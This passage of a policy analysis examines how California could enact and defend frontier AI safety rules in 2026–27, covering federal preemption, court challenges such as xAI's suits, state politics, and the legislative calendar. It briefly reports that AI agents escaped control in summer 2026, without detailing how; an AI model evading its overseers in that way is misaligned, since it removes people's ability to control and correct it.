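- **Expiry.** The framework and audit duties would have ended after three years, as would the bar on state laws unless Congress renewed it. Audits were to begin within a year and recur every six months, so each company might have had about five before the duty lapsed. Congress could then have renewed the bar without the duties.
- **Breadth.** The duties applied only to frontier developers, but the bar covered state laws on the development of any AI model. California's law on disclosing training data, for example, would probably have gone with nothing in its place, and its supporters would have had no reason to accept that trade.
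- **Enforcement.** Federal officials would have licensed the auditors and written the detailed rules. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies. State attorneys general could have sued in some circumstances, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

A safety group can't make the trade itself, either. It can support or oppose a federal bill, but members of Congress decide the final text. They might accept a ceiling that the group opposes, or promise strong duties and weaken them in the last week, as California's legislators did with SB 53. By then the group may already have told its allies that preemption is acceptable on the right terms.

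A federal floor would avoid most of these problems because states would give up very little. There could still be disputes over who decides whether a state law is more protective than the federal one, a question Broadband Breakfast raises about Trahan's revision. For example, it might be hard to say whether a state law that required fewer audits but allowed shutdown orders was more protective.

The larger difficulty is that a floor gives Republicans and the industry much less of what they wanted. Obernolte has not joined the revised bill, which will need Republican votes in the Senate, and a ceiling is the obvious concession to offer for them. If negotiators return to a ceiling in 2027, they may well do so while California's legislature is working on the November proposals. Companies would then have good reason to ask for preemption that takes effect before the governor can sign them.

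## Whether California's rules would survive in court

Federal courts, like Congress, could undo a California law. An AI company or the Justice Department can ask a judge to block one, sometimes before it takes effect. Nobody appears to have sued over SB 53 by early December 2026, but companies have sued over other state technology laws, and those cases give a fair idea of which duties California could defend in court.

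### What a president can do without Congress

An executive order is neither a federal statute nor a treaty, so it can't cancel a California statute. The Supreme Court enforced this limit in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), when it held that President George W. Bush could not make Texas courts reconsider a prisoner's case just by issuing a memorandum.

Federal officials can also sue to block a state law. According to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force*, this takes several steps: the Commerce Department refers the law to the Justice Department, the Justice Department goes to court, and a judge issues an injunction.

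Federal agencies can attach conditions to grants, but only conditions that Congress has authorized, because Congress controls spending. The Supreme Court also requires conditions to be clear in advance and related to the purpose of the grant. If an agency told California to stop enforcing SB 53 or lose broadband money, the state could object on all three grounds. Attorney General Bonta said in December 2025 that he would wait to sue until the administration took an action he could challenge, KQED reported. His office had already sued the administration 49 times that year.

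Finally, federal agencies can issue rules that displace state law, but only where Congress has given them that power. Congress has never passed a statute on frontier AI, so the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission would have to derive that power from statutes on telecommunications and deceptive business practices.

### The Justice Department's cases so far

The Attorney General created the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026. The founding memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), cites national security and the burden of 50 different regulatory regimes. By December the department appears to have taken part in two cases against state AI laws, both of which xAI had started.

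In April the Justice Department moved to join xAI's suit against Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. It argued that the ban violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended disparities by race and sex but exempted some discrimination meant to promote diversity. That argument would not work against SB 53, which does not address race or sex. The department did not tell reporters whether the case resulted from the Commerce Department's review of state laws, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

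xAI obtained a good deal of relief even though no judge ruled on the argument. Colorado, xAI and the department soon asked the court to suspend the case because legislators might change the law. In the joint motion, which StateScoop quotes, Colorado's attorney general said he did not intend to enforce the law until he had finished writing rules for it. A magistrate judge then protected companies from penalties until two weeks after any decision on an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Colorado replaced the law in May.

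The other case concerns Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images. In August the Justice Department supported xAI by filing a statement of interest, which let the department give its view without becoming a party, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

In November the Justice Department formed another AI group to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement against the misuse of AI. The group is also the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). The department's priorities may have changed since January, but it could still sue California at any time.

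### Interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states. Under a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause, courts have long held that states therefore may not unduly restrict that commerce, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) explains that a law that clearly discriminates against out-of-state businesses will usually fail. A law that treats everyone alike survives unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" relative to its local benefits, a test known as *Pike* balancing after a 1970 case.

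SB 53 applies the same thresholds to a developer in San Francisco and one in Seattle, so a challenger would have to object to its effects outside California. Pork producers tried this at the Supreme Court in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, wherever they were raised, and most pork sold there came from other states. The producers argued that a state law is almost automatically invalid if in practice it controls commerce in other states. All nine justices rejected that rule (NYU, *Supreme Court Rejects Challenge to California Law Alleged to Burden Out-of-State Industry*, 2023).

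The justices were more divided about balancing. Five thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, and six thought courts could weigh a law's burdens against its benefits. California won because only four justices held both views. Justices Sotomayor and Kagan accepted balancing but saw no substantial burden in that case. If the same justices considered a law with an obvious burden, those two might join the four, and California would have to show that the law's benefits justified the burden.

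A California rule on how companies develop AI might have difficulty surviving in court. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, Justice Gorsuch pointed out that pork producers could change all their farms, keep separate pigs for California, or stop selling there. But as Frazier argued, a frontier developer can't cheaply train a separate model for one state. The Supreme Court also left open what happens when two states' requirements conflict, and how much "sweeping extraterritorial effects" should count against a law.

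The Congressional Research Service is more doubtful about such challenges. It expects that challengers will now have to allege discrimination before a court does any balancing. It also notes that the majority urged "extreme caution" before striking down a state law on these grounds.

Congress can authorize state rules that would otherwise burden interstate commerce too much. The three frontier bills now before Congress would all leave stronger state laws in force. If one of them passed with clear enough wording, it could remove the commerce objection to California's rules. Safety groups might therefore protect years of state work by spending a few days on that clause.

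### When a state can make a company speak

A state that orders a company to publish something is regulating its speech, which brings in the First Amendment. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe the standards a court may apply:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the default when a state dictates what someone must say. The state must have a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and it rarely wins.
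- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The state needs a substantial interest, and its rule must directly advance that interest without going further than necessary.
- ***Zauderer* review**, named after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, is the most lenient. It covers commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial, and most laws survive it.

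Whether a court classifies a required disclosure as commercial speech often decides the case. A California law required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, disinformation and other categories of content. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment. Judge Smith (2024) wrote in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that the reports were not commercial speech because they would reveal a company's opinions on politically fraught subjects. California called the law a transparency measure, but Smith replied that the relevant question was what the law made transparent.

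It made little difference to Smith that companies had to describe only policies they already had. But he accepted that the policies themselves, as opposed to a company's opinions about them, may be commercial speech. A safety framework under SB 53 covers both how a company secures its model weights, which is a fact about its operations, and the point at which a model becomes dangerous, which is partly a matter of opinion.

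The same court also blocked a requirement in California's children's design code that online businesses report on the risks their products posed to children. The judges concluded that the requirement fell "well short" of satisfying strict scrutiny, according to the Reporters Committee, a press freedom group that filed a brief in the case. This is probably the most dangerous precedent for SB 53, which also requires companies to assess the risks of their own products. However, the children's code raised fears of censorship because it required businesses to judge whether content was harmful, while a developer that reports whether its model can help make a virus isn't judging anyone's speech.

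Scientific disagreement could still make California's rules harder to defend. Courts have rejected mandatory cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical in some foods, because experts disputed the risks, and experts also dispute catastrophic AI risk. California's best reply is that those laws made sellers repeat a warning they disagreed with, whereas SB 53 lets each developer give its own assessment. This area of law is still changing. In October 2026 the trade group NetChoice asked a federal court to strike down mental health warnings on social media, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*.

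### xAI's case against California

The first real test of an AI disclosure law is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, which requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, arguing that it compelled speech, was too vague, and took xAI's trade secrets without compensation.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's AI training data law. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help the public choose between models (quoted in Reason, 2026). xAI had discussed trade secrets only in general terms and had not identified any particular secret the law would expose, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI’s bid to block California AI training data law*.

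The ruling was a limited win for California. Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the more lenient test, because the Supreme Court has used that test mainly for misleading advertising. He also warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" as the case developed. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November, and one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ended. The court had not ruled by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*), and AB 2013 remains in force.

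Developers have not yet won a ruling that a state AI disclosure law is unconstitutional. The lack of a suit over SB 53 is weaker evidence that the law is valid, because companies that had already accepted most of its duties had little to gain from suing.

### National security and foreign affairs

Courts can strike down a state law that conflicts with federal policy even if Congress has not expressly banned state rules. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law against state agencies buying from companies that did business with Burma. Congress had given the president flexible power over sanctions on Burma, and the state's inflexible rule interfered with that power.

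*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is more worrying for California. The state had a disclosure law that required insurers to report policies they sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust. Congress had not passed a statute forbidding the law, but the Supreme Court struck it down by five votes to four because it interfered with the president's agreements with Germany and other countries on how to settle claims.

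Unlike those agreements, a presidential statement that America should dominate AI isn't a formal commitment to other governments, so it probably can't override SB 53. In the Colorado case, a Justice Department official said the state's law threatened national and economic security (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*), but the department's constitutional claim was about equal protection.

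The legal position would change if the president signed an agreement with China that limited AI development. The Justice Department could then argue, much as it did in *Garamendi*, that a different limit in California weakened the president's bargaining position. Safety groups want such an agreement more than almost anything else, but it might endanger the state cap they had worked for. Most would presumably accept losing the cap if the agreement was strong.

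### Which duties are safest

No court has ruled on any of the duties below, so the ratings are rough judgments about how much risk each would face.

| Duty | Interstate commerce | Speech | Conflict with federal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential incident reports | Low | Low | Low |
| Published safety framework | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Mandatory outside audits | Low to moderate | Low if the results stay private, moderate if companies must publish them | Low, except for classified work |
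| Emergency shutdown order | Moderate to high | Moderate | High if federal agencies use the model |
| Limit on recursive self-improvement | High | Low to moderate | Moderate, and higher if there is an international agreement |

**Incident reports** look safest. They are mostly factual, cost little, and go to officials who might need to act on them. Companies already report workplace deaths and defective medical devices to regulators. A developer could point out that Bernal treated data summaries as commercial speech because they help customers, which secret reports don't do. But even under a stricter test, California would have a strong interest in learning about emergencies and few ways to do so that are less intrusive.

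The First Amendment is the main legal threat to California's requirement that companies publish safety frameworks. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, connect disclosures to products, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. California could lower the risk by asking companies what tests they ran and what they found, and asking less about how worried they are. If a court still struck down the duty to publish, the state could try requiring companies to file their frameworks privately. Officials could then hold companies to their promises, but the public could no longer read the frameworks.

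Requiring **outside audits** mostly regulates conduct, since the company has to let someone examine its records. Free speech becomes an issue if the company must also publish the findings, as Illinois will require. Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges are warier of disclosures that make a product look harmful than of those that explain how it works. For that reason, an audit of whether a company kept its promises is easier to defend than one that judges the promises themselves, though the second would do more for safety. Companies may also object again that they would have to reveal trade secrets, and they could be more specific than xAI was because an auditor would be examining actual documents. Strict confidentiality rules would answer much of that objection.

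An **emergency shutdown order** would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge. If California ordered a company to stop running a model everywhere, people in every state would lose a tool they use to read, write and work. The company would argue that the order burdens interstate commerce and restricts free speech. It would also have a right to a hearing, though in a real emergency the state could hold the hearing promptly after the shutdown. The greatest legal risk is a conflict with federal agencies that rely on the model, because a state may not regulate the federal government's own operations. An order that covered only service to Californians and exempted federal users would be much easier to defend but would protect far fewer people.

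A **limit on recursive self-improvement** is probably the rule most vulnerable to legal challenge, and its chances depend on how legislators draft it. *Ross* would help California most if the state banned the sale of any model built through fully automated research, because such a ban, like the pork law, would set conditions on how a company makes a product sold in California. A company-wide cap would go further than the pork law, which let farmers raise pigs however they liked for customers in other states. The cap would bar a developer from selling any model in California because of research on models it never sold there.

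The sales ban is safer in court, but a company could avoid it by keeping its most dangerous models for internal use. The company-wide cap covers those models, but courts are more likely to strike it down. To defend the cap under *Pike*, California would have to convince judges that the danger to its residents was serious enough to justify slowing research across the country. SB 53's incident reports could be useful evidence, if officials can use them without breaching confidentiality.

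### What one ruling would do to the other states

A Ninth Circuit ruling against California would not bind courts in New York or Illinois, but a Supreme Court ruling would. Because the three states' frontier AI laws share so much text, a decision that California can't make developers publish safety frameworks would put the same requirement at risk in all three.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that xAI's challenge to a different law, AB 2013, could threaten all three if the company wins a broad free speech ruling. A win on vagueness or trade secrets would probably affect them much less. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which joined a brief against xAI, thinks the company is unlikely to win, but that a loss for California could prevent Congress as well as the states from requiring public transparency.

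A clear win for California would also help other states. If the Ninth Circuit applied the lenient test to AB 2013, companies would be much less likely to overturn similar disclosure laws, and legislators elsewhere could copy them with more confidence. A ruling that upheld AB 2013 under intermediate scrutiny would help less, because states would still have to show that each new law required no more than necessary.

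Safety groups should be more careful with disclosure bills than the bills' modest content suggests. If a court struck down a California cap on recursive self-improvement because of the cap's effect on interstate commerce, SB 53's reporting duties would probably survive. But a court loss over a badly drafted disclosure bill could set a precedent against the laws that safety groups have already won.

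A long court case can also do much of the same damage as a defeat. Bernal took about nine weeks to decide xAI's request for an injunction, and more than eight months then passed before the appeals court heard the case. AB 2013 stayed in force because Bernal denied the request. If xAI had won, California might have been unable to enforce the law against the company for most of 2026. If a group expects the critical period to come in 2027, a cap that a judge suspends for nine months may do little to help, even if California eventually wins.

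## Whether California politics can deliver stronger rules in time

A judge could suspend a cap on recursive self-improvement, but California has to enact one first. So far, State Senator Scott Wiener and Governor Gavin Newsom have largely decided the fate of the state's AI safety bills. Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, and Newsom vetoed the first and signed the second. Both men leave office in January 2027, just as the next attempt begins.

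### Why Newsom changed his position

Kuang attributes Newsom's turn toward stricter rules in 2026 to public alarm, caused partly by AI agents' escapes that summer. In early September, a researcher also resigned from Anthropic and warned that the technology could "kill all humans." Several industry leaders then endorsed a slowdown, and Newsom issued his order within weeks.

Those events can't explain why Newsom signed SB 53 a year earlier. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published just before the final votes in 2025, described pressure on him in both directions. Polls suggested most of his Democratic constituents didn't trust AI developers to regulate themselves, and as a possible presidential candidate he could benefit from standing up to them. But Jim Steyer, the founder of the children's media group Common Sense Media, said Newsom "needs money from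 the tech industry." The venture capitalist Ron Conway, a longtime ally, might also have persuaded him that SB 53 was too much like the bill he had vetoed.

Even after SB 53's sponsors had given up audits and most of the penalties, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, put the chance that the bill would become law that month at only about 75 percent.

Newsom's presidential ambitions explain less of his support for AI safety rules than they seem to. He can't run for governor again, and many people expect him to run for president in 2028, according to WNYC's *Republican Steve Hilton to face Democrat Xavier Becerra for California governor*. He released the November recommendations in Washington and accused Trump of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse," as Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports. But people already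 expected him to run for president when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Ambition gives a politician a reason to follow voters and donors, whether or not they want stronger rules.

By autumn 2026 voters were alarmed, OpenAI was asking for a tougher law, and even Conway had come to regret giving money to a political group that opposed AI rules, according to an aide. Newsom could therefore support strict rules at much less political risk than in 2024. We can't separate the effects of alarm, polls and money, because all three changed at about the same time. If this account is roughly right, though, his support depended on conditions that could reverse, and a few quiet months might weaken other politicians' support for strict rules too.

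### What Becerra has promised

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra was much more cautious during the campaign. On 18 September, the day of Newsom's order, CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reported that neither he nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, had committed to firm policies on AI safety. The policies they declined to endorse included two requirements Newsom had called for that day. StateScoop reported that Becerra did propose stronger enforcement of the state's existing AI safety laws.

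He was cautious on other issues too. CalMatters found that he wouldn't say how many homes he wanted the state to build or how he would cut waste in public healthcare, so it is hard to tell whether he had doubts about AI rules in September or was just avoiding promises.

In November, after winning, he called Newsom's report "a starting point that I will build on." He said he would move quickly with the legislature on safety standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority," according to *Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026).

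That list leaves out the cap on recursive self-improvement, though that may only be because the statement is short. People who fear an emergency in 2027 care about the cap more than any other proposal, and companies would probably fight it hardest. A group should ask Becerra's staff whether he supports the cap before committing a year's work to it.

Even his support might not bring the cap into use quickly. The November report proposes giving the state standby authority to impose one if automated AI research creates a material risk of catastrophe, but advises against imposing one immediately. *Newsom*, on the grassroots campaign website AI Special Session, quotes that advice and asks legislators to ignore it. If legislators follow it instead, the cap will take effect only after the law passes and the governor's officials decide that the danger is great enough.

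Becerra will also have other problems to deal with. WNYC noted that the next governor would inherit a large deficit along with the state's high cost of living, homelessness and wildfire risk. His promise is an improvement on his position in September, but he hasn't yet had to give up anything for it.

### After Wiener

San Francisco elected Wiener to Congress over Connie Chan, a city supervisor whom Nancy Pelosi had endorsed, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*. Sacramento loses the legislator with the most experience of getting a frontier AI bill through both houses. Three others could take over much of his work:

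- **Josh Becker**, a state senator, has proposed what Wolffe calls a first-of-its-kind bill on pacing AI development.
- **Jerry McNerney**, a state senator and former member of Congress, wrote SB 813 and has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations.
- **Rebecca Bauer-Kahan**, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, wrote AB 1405. At an October hearing on SB 53, she promised a "comprehensive" package of bills as soon as the legislature returned, according to Leathley (2026), in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*.

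In June, McNerney also worked with other lawmakers to set standards for independent assessments of AI systems (Webster, 2026, *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills*).

Enacting stronger rules in California therefore depends less on any one legislator than it did in 2024, but just as much on the governor, because the legislature almost never overrides a veto. Legislators with separate bills can also get in each other's way. If Becker's bill and McNerney's define a frontier developer differently, or if companies can use their support for the milder bill as a reason to reject the other, safety groups may have to spend much of the spring getting their allies to agree.

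Wiener now wants stronger AI rules from Congress than he ever got from California. On 3 December he called for "very strong action" in the new Congress's first 100 days, which would end in mid-April. *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he wants to block recursive self-improvement until strong safeguards exist, "if ever," and to cap the computing power companies use for research and training. He is only "cautiously optimistic" that Congress can restrain the industry (Newsroom America, *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push*, 2026). He will be a freshman, though in the majority party (Pho, *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world’s congressional pick*, 2026). New members of Congress can rarely write a bill and steer it through themselves, as he could in Sacramento.

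### Election money

In August 2025 opponents of AI regulation set up two political committees that seemed likely to dominate the next election. Leading the Future started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Conway and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Meta started its own committee for California. Transformer said both were meant to discourage AI regulation.

Leading the Future has since done badly. Three weeks before the election, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the committee had raised nothing in the previous quarter and had spent only $28.4 million. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff.

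| Committee | Position on AI rules | Amount reported by mid-October 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and affiliates | Opposes most of them | $28.4 million spent, over $20 million left | Its main target, Alex Bores, lost, but the winner also supports regulation |
| Meta's California committee | Opposes them | Not reported | Unclear |
| Public First | Supports them | Another $3 million to a super PAC backing Wiener | Wiener won |
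| Tomorrow Together | Supports them | $4 million in announced spending | Unclear |
| Guardrails Alliance | Supports them | $1.2 million spent against candidates backed by Leading the Future | Unclear |

Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. He lost to Micah Lasher, who later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future even spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who co-sponsored a bill to let the government shut down dangerous models.

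Wiener's victory is also weak evidence about the effect of campaign money. The race was close, so a few million dollars may have mattered, but he was one of the best-known politicians in San Francisco, largely because of his work on housing.

Most of this spending went to congressional races, so we can learn little from it about California politics. Meta's committee is the one aimed at the state, and there is little public evidence of what it has achieved. A legislator deciding how to vote in 2027 might still worry about the committee. At most, we can conclude from 2026 that a large budget didn't make opposing AI regulation popular.

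### When companies ask for rules

Some developers now support rules in California. Anthropic supported SB 53, and in October it wrote to Newsom that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks, according to Leathley. OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 after the Hugging Face attack. Axios found that both companies had been heavily involved in promoting bills and ballot measures, often alongside online safety groups.

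Wiener's opponents criticized the support he received from Public First, which gets much of its money from Anthropic. He replied that the group backed him because he was the first legislator in the country to introduce and pass AI regulation. His reply is plausible, since he wrote SB 1047 while Anthropic still had objections to it.

A company can also influence a movement without changing anybody's mind, by funding groups that already agree with it, which then grow faster than groups with stricter demands. Or it may support one rule to prevent others. Transformer reported that Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, suspected in 2025 that OpenAI's proposals on state and federal rules really aimed to "make the number of bills go down."

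Anthropic's letter suggests a way to test whether groups the company funds are independent. A court can block a model only after somebody has gathered evidence and filed a case, which may take too long in an emergency. A group funded by Anthropic will seem more independent if it also asks for officials to have the power to act first and defend the order in court afterward, and less independent if it drops the idea because Anthropic prefers courts. Company support is still useful, because Newsom's history suggests that governors sign AI bills more readily when part of the industry supports them.

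### Whether a Democratic label costs Republican votes

A federal law will need some Republican votes, and working through California is a poor way to win them. The state has nearly twice as many registered Democrats as Republicans, and Gavin Newsom, a likely Democratic presidential candidate, is now the best-known supporter of strict AI rules. A Republican who votes for a federal version of "Newsom's framework" in 2027 might give him an achievement to campaign on in 2028.

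Votes provide a little evidence that the California label matters. California's Senate, which had ten Republicans at the time, passed SB 53 by 29 to 8, so the opposition was probably mostly Republican. The Illinois House passed a stricter bill by 110 to 0. But the Illinois vote came later, when AI safety was a bigger issue, and some frontier companies had endorsed that bill.

Republicans in Congress have also overturned California rules with national effects before. In 2025 they voted to cancel the federal permission that let California phase out new gasoline cars, and 35 House Democrats joined them. The phase-out would have affected what millions of people could buy, so it was a much easier target than a law about AI companies' safety plans.

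There is better evidence that Republicans will accept California's ideas under another name. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, used many of SB 53's definitions in his federal draft. Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own AI bill in mid-September (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, joined the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act two weeks after Newsom attacked Trump's AI policy in Washington.

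Existing polls show that many Republican voters want AI rules, but they don't test whether the same voters turn against a rule when they hear that it comes from California. Estimates of how much Republican support a rule would lose this way are therefore mostly guesswork. A fairly inexpensive survey could settle the question by describing one policy to two groups of Republicans and mentioning California to only one of them.

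The risk that working in California will alienate Republicans is probably small enough to manage. A group can work on a bill in Sacramento and still cite Utah and Illinois when it talks to Republican offices in Washington. The risk would grow if Newsom made AI safety central to a presidential campaign, which safety groups can't prevent.

### The calendar

The new legislature meets on 7 December 2026, and members can introduce bills that day. Under the state constitution, a bill normally has to wait 30 days before a committee can hear it. In odd-numbered years both houses usually finish in mid-September, and the governor then has about a month to sign or veto the bills they passed. An ordinary bill from the 2027 session would therefore take effect on 1 January 2028.

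Jurkovic's deadline of 6 to 12 months falls between mid-May and mid-November 2027. An ordinary bill would take effect seven weeks after even the later date. Companies might start complying as soon as the governor signs the bill, but their response to SB 53 gives little reason to expect that. Anthropic and xAI published their California frameworks in the last two weeks before that law took effect.

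| Route | Approval needed | Likely start | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill | Majority of each house and the governor | 1 January 2028 | Too late for a 12-month deadline |
| Bill with an urgency clause | Two-thirds of each house and the governor | On signing, perhaps spring 2027 | Needs more votes and can't create a new office |
| Special session bill | Majority of each house and the governor | Around late July 2027 | A governor has to call the session |
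| Budget-related bill | Majority of each house and the governor | Late June or July 2027 | Competes with everything else in the budget |
| Executive order | The governor | At once | Directs state agencies, not developers |

An urgency clause makes a bill take effect as soon as the governor signs it. It requires 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly, and abstaining has the same effect as voting no. SB 1047 and SB 53 each got 29 votes in their final Senate votes, although Wiener's seat will be empty until San Francisco elects a successor. The Assembly is the harder house. SB 1047 got 49 votes there, five fewer than an urgency clause requires, and 16 members didn't vote. Some of them might have supported the bill if it had needed their votes, and the issue has become much more prominent since.

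The constitution also bars urgency bills from creating a state office or changing an officer's duties. Legislators who want a new AI regulator might have to put it in a separate, slower bill. They could probably use an urgency bill for rules that apply directly to companies, such as a duty to report escapes or a limit on automated research.

A special session would not necessarily put a law into effect quickly. Under the state constitution, a law passed in one takes effect on the 91st day after the session ends unless the bill meets the requirements for urgency, so Wolffe's report that it would take effect immediately is true only for an urgency bill. Newsom called a special session on gasoline prices in December 2022 and signed the resulting law in late March, and it took effect on 26 June 2023. If Becerra called one on AI when he took office on 4 January and it moved at the same speed,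 the law would take effect in late July.

Newsom could have called a special session himself. Newsroom America reported that several safety organizations, including AVERI, which works on audits of frontier AI, asked the state to act at once. Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026) quotes him on 23 November saying he would love to do it but "I need a partner." Legislative leaders hadn't publicly agreed. A governor can summon legislators but can't make them pass anything, so by December the decision had effectively fallen to Becerra. Becerra's spokesman didn't immediately answer when Wolffe asked about it.

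The budget may be the most promising route for a group that can't count on a two-thirds vote. The legislature must pass a budget by 15 June, and the bills that go with it need only a majority and take effect on signing. Legislators often put policy changes into these bills. But the governor and legislative leaders negotiate the bills mostly in private, so a small group needs the support of one of those few people and may not see the final text until three days before the vote.

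An executive order is the fastest tool but also the weakest. Newsom said on 1 December that his next order would let agencies "hit the ground running" on laws he expected to pass within months. That could save time, because a law requiring approved auditors can't work until the state has approved some. A governor can also put conditions on state contracts. After Newsom tightened contract standards for AI companies in spring 2026, policy specialists told Axios that his order might lack strong legal force but would influence companies that wanted the state's business.

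The governor has much greater powers during a declared state of emergency, and emergency orders can have the force of law. State law lists cyberterrorism as a possible cause of such an emergency. Using these powers to stop AI research that hadn't yet hurt anyone would be hard to justify, and a company would probably sue the same day. The powers would be more useful after a serious attack.

California can probably act within 12 months if its leaders want to, but not within six unless two-thirds of both houses agree. Moses similarly wrote in November that passing a bill in time would be much harder if timelines are short, "although not impossible." The ordinary legislative calendar is fast enough for a group that expects more time than Jurkovic does, and it is still usually faster than Congress.

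### Fifteen staff members

The estimate of 15 full-time staff comes from Jurkovic. It has spread mainly because Moses repeated it with surprise. Moses gave no list of names or method to support it, so it is best treated as one informed person's guess.

Moses's list of two organizations was clearly incomplete, so it doesn't show that 15 is too high. It omitted Secure AI Project, AVERI and Citizen Safe AI, all of which the governor's office quoted in support of the November recommendations. We can't get a better number from those quotes, because a group can praise a report without having any staff in Sacramento. The true figure could easily be 10 or 30, and it has probably risen since November.

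The comparison with industry is better supported. OpenAI alone hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic connections in the year before August 2025, according to a Politico report that Transformer cites. Even if California has 30 safety advocates, a handful of companies can easily hire more lobbyists than that.

How much a new person adds also depends on what the field lacks. As of December 2026, at least four legislators have drafted bills and the next governor has promised to act, so the field already has attention. But it may well lack people who can check a definition overnight, negotiate with a committee's staff or explain to a hesitant Assembly member why a bill needs an urgency clause. Someone who has done that work before probably adds as much as several people who haven't.

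### 23,552 phone calls

In a post, Ben AI Safety takes the estimate of the calls needed to pass a law from a model that a user called mdickens wrote in Squiggle, a programming language for estimates with uncertain inputs. The only fact about California in the post's explanation of the number is the state's population.

The estimate's five digits of precision are unjustified, and the post gives no range of possible answers, although Squiggle is designed to show one. California has 120 legislators, so the total comes to about 196 calls per office over five months. That might impress an office that rarely hears about AI but make little difference to one whose member has already decided. Population is also an odd basis for the estimate, because the number of undecided members, the content of the bill and the governor's opinion all seem more important.

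The effect of calls is also hard to judge from past campaigns. People are more likely to call about popular bills, which are more likely to pass anyway, so organizers may credit the calls for a law that would have passed without them. Becerra has already promised legislation on most of the recommendations, so some of it may well pass even if nobody calls.

The schedule is demanding. The post sets a target of 50 calls by 1 December and projects that the total will roughly quadruple in December and again in January. Nearly 14,000 calls would have to come in April alone. Even if the campaign succeeded, an ordinary bill would take effect in January 2028, eight months after the post's earliest date for superintelligence.

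Still, the calls take little time. AI Special Session asks each supporter to make three calls, which it estimates takes about five minutes. At that rate, 23,552 calls would take nearly 8,000 people a total of about 650 hours, or 16 weeks of one person's full-time work. Finding those people is harder. If the estimated number of calls is too low by a factor of ten, the campaign would need almost 80,000 callers, far more than a small group can organize by May.

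A smaller, more targeted campaign makes more sense. An urgency clause could fail in the Assembly by a few votes, as it would have with the number of votes SB 1047 received, so calls from the districts of 15 or 20 hesitant members would help far more than the same number of calls from across the state. Callers should also ask for something specific, such as a vote for the urgency clause or for a cap that starts immediately, because a legislator can agree with a general request for AI safety and then vote for the mildest bill available.
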